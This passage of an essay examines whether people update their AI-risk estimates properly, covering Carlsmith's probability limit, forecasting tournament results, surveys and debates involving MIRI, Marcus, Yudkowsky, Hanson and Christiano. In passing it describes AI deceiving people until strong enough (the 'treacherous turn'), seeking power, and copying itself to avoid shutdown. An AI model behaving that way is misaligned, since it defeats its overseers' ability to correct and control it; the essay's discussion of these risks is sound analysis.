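Then GPT-6 arrives, much as you predicted, and your probability of catastrophe jumps to 50%. Carlsmith uses a bet to show how this can lose you money. Before GPT-6, you expected a ticket paying $100 in a catastrophe to be worth $20 if GPT-6 turned out scary smart, so you would have agreed to sell it for $30 in that case. Now you think the ticket is worth $50, but you have to sell it for $30.

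Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake in a 2021 report, where he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that people would develop the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Dividing 5 by 65 gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI is developed. He was therefore predicting that, once machines outperformed people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would on average be 92% confident that things would turn out fine. When he thought about it, he expected to be much more frightened than that. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

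People who expect to become more alarmed about AI have reason to raise their estimates of the risk now only if they expect that alarm to be justified. Someone with a fear of flying knows that they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but that is no reason to think so now. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self on AI, because he will have seen much more of it by then. He accepts that if he then finds advanced AI less frightening than he expected, he should also conclude that he was too worried before. A sceptic could reply that impressive machines, like planes, trigger fears that aren't justified. The arithmetic can't settle that disagreement, but to apply it, both sides have to say in advance how they expect to react and whether they would trust the reaction.

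People should usually expect to move towards what they now think is true, so someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely should generally expect to worry less over time. Katja Grace of AI Impacts gave Carlsmith an example of an exception. In her example, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, you will pass a sign saying so after a mile. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. After a mile, there is an 80% chance that you will have seen no sign and your estimate will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that you will have seen the sign and it will drop to zero. You should therefore expect to become more worried, even though you will probably survive.

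Someone can think about AI in this way if they believe that AGI will probably arrive, that it carries a small risk, and that evidence about the risk will come late. They should worry more as AGI gets closer, then relax if the danger proves small. But the rise in worry has a limit. Carlsmith's original 5% estimate could have risen to about 8% if he had learned that advanced AI was certain to arrive by 2070. To raise it further, he would have needed either new evidence that such AI was dangerous or a reason to think that the 5% had been wrong.

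### How much more worried can you expect to become?

Carlsmith gives a general limit: there should never be more than a 1/x chance that your credence will grow x-fold. It follows from conservation of expected evidence. Let p be your credence today and q the chance that it will ever reach x times p. Imagine writing down your credence at the moment it gets there, or its final value if it never does. The average of the numbers you might write down has to equal p. The cases where it gets there contribute at least q × xp to that average, and the other cases can't contribute less than zero. So

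q × xp ≤ p, and therefore q ≤ 1/x

In the boat example, going from 8% to 10% is a 1.25-fold rise, which can have at most an 80% chance, and its chance is exactly 80%. The person who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 18% breaks the rule. Going from 18% to 50% is a 2.8-fold rise, which can have at most a 36% chance, but theirs had an 80% chance.

The limit is strictest for people with extreme views. If you put the risk at 1%, there should be at most a 10% chance of your ever reaching 10%. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at one in five million and later thought even that was too high, though he also doubts that anyone can usefully estimate it. Someone with that estimate should think there is at most a one in 50,000 chance that they will ever reach 1%. If a good new model would take them to 1%, they must have been almost certain that no such model would appear.

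The same goes for people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone at 99.99% gives survival a 0.01% chance, which would have to rise a hundredfold for their credence in doom to fall to 99%. They should therefore be at least 99% sure that this will never happen. Someone at 90% should see at most a one in five chance of ever falling to 50%. Carlsmith recalls someone worried about AI saying in 2018 that they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. That rule violates conservation of expected evidence just as badly as a sceptic's refusal to learn from an impressive model.

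Carlsmith doesn't want people to defend an old number to look consistent. If you once said 0.1% and now think 10%, the old estimate may simply have been bad, and the best response is to say "oops" and move the whole way. He also doubts that anyone's stated credence is backed by a full set of expectations about the future. Someone asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato might change their answer by a factor of billions a moment later without having received any strong new evidence. So a large jump shows that something was wrong with either the old estimate or the new one, but it doesn't show which.

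### Forecasts scored against outcomes

Accuracy scores are a better test of whether people updated too slowly than the direction of their revisions. In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines* (Hadshar, 2023) describes four stages in which participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. They had incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. On long-run questions, where nobody can check the answer for decades, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. Participants made their last changes on October 31, a month before OpenAI released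 ChatGPT.

The superforecasters' median date for an AI that could pass a set of tests much like those in two Metaculus questions was 2060, compared with 2046 for the nine AI experts who answered. The Metaculus forecasts were 2028 and 2040. In a survey soon afterwards, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI would be able to replace human labour entirely, or would transform the economy as much as if it could.

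Those dates are still in the future, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on AI. QuALITY tests how well a model understands long texts.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | AI experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
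| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Progress in language models lay behind all four mistakes, so they are not independent. But both groups clearly expected too little of AI, and the superforecasters expected less than the experts. They were not pessimistic about technology in general, since both groups expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

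A bad score in 2025 on a forecast from 2022 shows that the forecast was poor, but not that the forecaster was slow to update, because nobody could change their answer after October 2022. Judging how quickly people updated requires forecasts from before and after a piece of news. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) has some. In the summer of 2022, Google's Minerva model raised the record on MATH from 7% to 50%. At the start of the tournament, at about the same time, superforecasters had given only a 5% chance that the record would pass 55% by 2024. They raised their forecasts considerably before the tournament ended. But a year later, Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the 2024 result would exceed a level that the superforecasters' revised forecasts had given only a 5% chance of being exceeded.

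So the superforecasters had a poor starting forecast and then probably moved too little, although Metaculus had an extra year of news by that time. Steinhardt found a clearer case of underreaction on the prediction market Hypermind. In July 2022, traders there expected the best MMLU score a year later to be 72.5%. Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two published methods would already give 74.2%, and the actual score was far above the range the traders thought likely. In his comparison, which covers only two benchmarks, the Metaculus crowd did better than any other group and slightly better than Steinhardt himself, even though Yudkowsky had said they needed a whack on the head.

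*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes from the same data that machine learning researchers had improved by the second year while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. However, Steinhardt based his poor opinion of the researchers in the first year on hallway conversations. In the second year he scored formal forecasts by people who had chosen to make them and had a little money at stake, so it isn't clear that anyone had learned from the first year's mistakes.

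More recent forecasts have missed in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts from 421 people, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on a test of machine learning research and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It was too high on the coding test SWE-bench Verified (88%, against an actual 81%) and too low on a cybersecurity test (62%, against an actual 82%). They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was about $30 billion. People with shorter timelines were no more accurate than the rest. Lifland and Kokotajlo also overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%.

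By autumn 2026, most of the errors were again underestimates of AI progress. Todd (2026) found in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that, over the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

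Todd's explanation of his own misses shows how hard it is to identify slow updating. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and he often put his forecasts halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. If both trends seemed about equally likely to continue, that was a sensible forecast, even though it was bound to be wrong whichever one did. He also misjudged how quickly low benchmark scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since.

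Superforecasters as a group may have caught up. In the spring of 2026, those on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the panel's experts did. In the 2022 tournament, experts had expected faster progress than superforecasters, though many of the participants were different.

These scores don't show whose risk estimates to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each tournament participant's accuracy with their views on extinction and other long-term dangers, and found that every correlation was close to zero. The next large set of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the AI experts gave it 9%.

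## Have arguments about AI risk outlived the evidence against them?

Forecasting scores can't yet settle how dangerous AI is, so critics of AI risk warnings examine the arguments behind them instead. They complain that the case for catastrophe has lost several of its supporting arguments since 2014, while its defenders are as worried as ever.

A belief about AI risk shows belief perseverance only if its original support has failed and confidence in it has not fallen. In the firefighter experiment, psychologists could withdraw everything the students had read, but nobody can withdraw everything behind a person's belief about AI. Someone whose original argument failed may also have found another.

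Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that AI's abilities will jump suddenly. You put the risk of catastrophe at 40% if they jump and 10% if progress is gradual, which makes 25% overall. If you then become sure that progress will be gradual, your estimate should fall to 10%. You can justify staying at 25% only if you have found a new reason to think gradual progress is that dangerous. That reason counts for less if you would have kept looking until you found one.

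### The case since *Superintelligence*

The best-known early statement of the case is Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) showed how much of it depends on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Bostrom's main worry was the alignment problem, the difficulty of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. The jump explains why people couldn't solve this by trial and error, since they would have no weaker systems to practise on. It also explains how one AI could get far enough ahead of its rivals to overpower everyone, and it supports the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough that it no longer has to. If progress were gradual, weaker AIs would presumably try to deceive people first and get caught.

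Later arguments no longer assumed a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace argued that if companies deployed AI widely before solving alignment, human values would gradually lose their influence over the future. Others worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people value. Adamczewski found these arguments less detailed than Bostrom's, and thought the dangers unrelated to alignment would rarely threaten humanity's existence.

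Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a case for measured scepticism in a talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018). In an interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he said the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny, given how much money and how many careers depended on them. But he also supported expanding the field, as 80,000 Hours noted when it published the interview.

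One reply is that the AI safety community's membership changed more than its members' beliefs did. Some of those who now stress misuse already did so in 2010, but nobody then counted them as part of the community. Another reply is that many people who worried about a sudden jump never thought it likely, only likely enough to prepare for. Ruling it out would then have lowered their estimates of the risk by less than the 15 points in the example above.

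A direct reply to Adamczewski is that developers who notice early that an AI has the wrong goals may still not know how to fix them, and may deploy the AI anyway because it is useful. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, review a newer version of the case for AI risk, in which advanced AI would, under certain assumptions, seek power as a means to its other goals and might get it. Gradual progress gives people more time to respond to this danger but doesn't remove it.

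These replies show that a person could have stayed worried without contradicting themselves. It is harder to tell whether most people stayed worried for these reasons, because few of them published a numerical estimate for each version of the argument.

### Knowing human values and acting on them

A more specific charge concerns the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Some of its older writing emphasized how hard it is to specify what people want. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, you ask a wish-granting machine to get your mother out of a burning building, and the machine blows up the building, which throws her clear.

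In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 could judge cases like this about as well as most people. Developers could therefore use a model's judgements as a workable description of human values, something MIRI had seemed to think would be very hard to obtain. Barnett argued that MIRI should have become somewhat less worried, because one of the obstacles it had described had turned out smaller than expected. He did not claim that MIRI had predicted AI would never understand people.

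Yudkowsky and his colleague Rob Bensinger answered that they had always expected a very capable AI to know what people want, and that the difficulty was making it act on that knowledge. Bensinger had made this distinction long before GPT-4, in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care".

The essay shows that MIRI didn't retreat to a new position, but it doesn't fully answer Barnett. By conservation of expected evidence, MIRI can treat GPT-4's good judgement as no evidence at all only if poor judgement would not have worried it either. Models that talked fluently about everything except right and wrong would probably have alarmed people at MIRI. If so, the good result should have reassured them, though perhaps only a little, because a model that rates everyday outcomes sensibly could still make mistakes that a much more capable AI would exploit.

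The dispute resumed in 2025, when Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier complained that they still relied on an explosive burst of self-improvement, as they had long before language models, and hardly defended the idea. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the central argument doesn't need such a burst. The book bases much of its case on how companies make modern AI. It argues that developers train a model instead of writing out its instructions, that they can't read its goals from the resulting numbers, and that training it to behave well doesn't determine what it will want.

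That is new support, so the book is not a clear case of perseverance. The authors' conclusion has also changed, which counts against the suspicion that they would have reached the same one however AI was built. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, in 2006 MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, was asking for money to build a self-improving AI itself. Its leaders now say that nobody should build one. They became more worried as training became the dominant method, which was the right response if training an opaque model is more dangerous than designing an AI by hand.

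### Sceptics and the moving bar

Sceptics face the matching charge that whenever AI passes their test, they set a harder one. The usual target is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who in January 2020 published a list of simple questions that GPT-2 got wrong. In one, six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, and GPT-2 gave the total as seventeen. GPT-3 handled many such questions better. That August, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a new list of failures. In one, somebody adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and in GPT-3's continuation the drinker is dead.

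In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander noted that newer models could answer many of the questions on both lists, and predicted that larger ones would answer most of the rest. Marcus replied that his argument had never depended on particular questions, which he used to show that the models had no reliable understanding of the world. He said each new model still made the same kinds of mistakes.

This is a fair defence of a claim about reliability, because a model can pass every question on an old list and still be unreliable, especially if its developers have seen the list. But if the failures were evidence that the models lacked understanding, the later successes must be evidence that they had gained some. A sceptic who publishes each new failure and ignores the later successes is counting only the results that support their view.

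Marcus also set his criteria in advance, as his critics ask sceptics to do. In May 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on what AI could do in 2029. He listed five tasks, including following the plot of a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and converting published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. He would lose if AI could do three of them.

### One debate, two scorecards

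In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began a long debate about whether AI would "go FOOM". Yudkowsky thought that one AI, perhaps built by a small team, could improve itself within weeks or hours until it far surpassed everything else in the world. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to speed up growth enormously, but he thought the improvement would come from many AI systems and companies across the economy building on one another's work.

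Yudkowsky later said that he had come off better than Hanson, given what had happened since. Jotto999 objected in a post that this was an opinion formed after the fact, about claims that nobody could score. Christiano tried to score them in the comments on that post in May 2022.

He thought Yudkowsky had done better in the debate overall. Hanson had estimated that human-level AI was about 300 years away, after asking researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability. One of them, Melanie Mitchell, had estimated that work on analogies had come 5% of the way in twenty years. Christiano tried ten of Mitchell's letter puzzles on an OpenAI model, which got nine right. Hanson had also expected AI to use Cyc, a huge database of hand-written facts, well before it could use ordinary human writing.

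But Christiano thought Yudkowsky was losing on the central question of the debate. AI projects now cost billions of dollars, and progress came mostly from scale and engineering. The idea that nine people could take over the world with AI looked even less plausible than it had in 2008. Christiano still expected something like the growth Yudkowsky had described, but over years instead of months and with the proceeds spread across much of the economy.

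Oliver Habryka looked at the same companies and disagreed. He thought OpenAI had employed about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 when it released GPT-3, and that a handful of them had done most of the work. He said someone could have argued in 2016 that teams of 500 had already put the frontier out of reach for smaller teams, and then a team of about ten reached it. Christiano thought the teams behind those two models were even smaller, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that the models were nowhere near taking over the world, and that the projects had grown as the models became more capable.

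Ten months later, another participant, Zack M. Davis, counted the names on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4 and got 290. The list included legal and product management staff, but Habryka accepted it as "definitely counterevidence". He said he had become less confident in the importance of small teams over the past year, though the count did not refute his view, which had allowed for large teams too. He still expected many small groups to stay within about twelve months of the frontier. In 2022 the two men had mostly reinterpreted facts they both knew, whereas Habryka's concession came after a new fact that was more likely under Christiano's view than under his own.

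A later essay, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, went through the record up to 2013 item by item and put Hanson slightly ahead.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Better so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first, AI or computer copies of human brains? | AI | Copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
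| Will one project's improvements help other projects? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |

Readers disagree even about these verdicts. The essay gives Hanson the third item because nearly everyone now uses the same kind of neural network, and developers routinely reuse parts of one model in another. Others give it to Yudkowsky because two language models can't simply exchange knowledge, and companies usually train each new model from scratch. Davis remarked in 2022 that explaining why your own view is "less surprised" by events is not much harder than rationalising the view in the first place.

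Both debaters conceded some points. By 2011 Hanson accepted that Cyc might hold too little information or have the wrong format. Yudkowsky later said he could imagine developers scaling an AI past human level without the self-improvement he had told Hanson would be necessary. This made it more plausible to him that AI might stay somewhat above human level for a while, though he wasn't sure that would help anyone. Neither changed his conclusion about the danger. In a later debate, *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira debate AI x-risk*, Hanson still put the risk below 1%, while Shapira, whose position is close to Yudkowsky's, put it at about 50%.

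Yudkowsky and Christiano managed to agree on one bet, about whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky gave it 16%. AI did reach gold level. If those numbers reflect their whole outlooks, a neutral observer should double the odds they give Yudkowsky's outlook over Christiano's. But Christiano had warned that the result would be mostly noise, because the question was so far from their main disagreements.

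### What researchers say about extinction

The AI Impacts surveys give a broader measure of change. AI Impacts asked researchers about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). It also asked some respondents in 2022, and nearly all in 2023, directly about extinction, which in the table includes similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The figures come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and from Grace and colleagues.

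| Question | Average in 2022 | Average in 2023 | Median in both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that HLMI's long-run effect is "extremely bad" | 14% | 9% | 5% |
| Chance that AI causes extinction | 15.7% | 16.2% | 5% |
| Chance that failure to control AI causes extinction | 20.5% | 19.4% | 10% |

The two extinction averages moved by about a point or less, well within what chance would produce, since only about 150 people answered each question in 2022. The larger change was in the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, which fell from 48% to 38%. Over the same period, the forecast date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier. These results are consistent, because the risk questions in the table set no deadline, but someone who thinks people need time to make AI safe should have become more worried.

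Opinion on a central argument for danger was just as steady. Survey respondents judged the argument that AI that does nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The share who thought it at least about as likely as not to be right was 51% in 2016, 54% in 2022 and 53% in 2023.

The steady 5% is weak evidence of conviction. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This makes it unlikely that the figure came from people already worried about AI responding at a higher rate, but it also suggests that many people choose 5% for anything that seems unlikely and serious. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending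 on the wording. Those who first saw example odds for rare events gave much lower numbers. If an estimate depends that much on wording, we can't infer much about stubbornness from its failure to change with the news.

### Eighty hours of argument

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had thought much harder about their answers, but few changed their minds. The superforecasters' final median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI experts' was 3%.

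The tournament's organisers then tried a smaller and more intensive format. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes an eight-week project in spring 2023 with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts in the field who were concerned about AI. They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

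The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the project's arguments were not the reason their estimates changed.

The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed about what would happen after powerful AI arrived. Both put the chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at about 90%. But the median date by which AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement well, since each group could summarise the other's arguments. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals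 when humans arrived.

The gap nearly closes over a thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) called this agreement one of the most thought-provoking results. These outcomes include much more than extinction, so the similar forecasts don't show that the sceptics privately shared the other group's fear.

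The small movement looks more reasonable given how little even one of the best cruxes was expected to narrow the disagreement. That crux was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Sceptics would worry more if this was found, and the concerned group would worry less if it wasn't. Participants' answers implied that learning the result would close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points separating a typical pair. Most of the cruxes that mattered to one group mattered much less to the other.

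A lack of evidence can't be the whole explanation, though, because each group also learned that thoughtful people disagreed with it by a factor of 250. If both groups had trusted each other's judgement as much as their own and taken the geometric mean of their odds, they would have ended near 2%. Instead, each gave its own judgement far more weight. One of the most informative cruxes for both was whether their peers would change their minds, which suggests that loyalties or shared habits of thought influenced them somewhat.

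The concerned group also gave more weight to long theoretical arguments than the sceptics did. One commenter on the results suggested that this was unavoidable, because anyone predicting a break with history has to rely on theory. Another replied that this was probably the right explanation but not a good defence of the concerned group, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong. Superforecasters have good records and little to lose by admitting that the risk is 2%, whereas people who work on AI safety have reason to want their work to matter. If a long theoretical argument can't persuade such forecasters that the risk is even 1%, it is probably not good enough. However, the superforecasters' record should count for less on AI than on world politics, since they underestimated AI progress more than the experts did in the 2022 tournament.

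The two groups' current estimates also limit how likely they can think a large change of view is. By Carlsmith's limit, someone at 0.12% can consistently see at most a 1.2% chance of ever reaching 10%, while someone at 20% can see up to an 80% chance of one day falling to 1%. So the sceptics had to regard strong evidence of danger as very unlikely, while the concerned group could expect to become much less worried if the next few years went well. Most of the project's questions will have answers in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much people should then trust the more accurate group's forecasts for the rest of the century.
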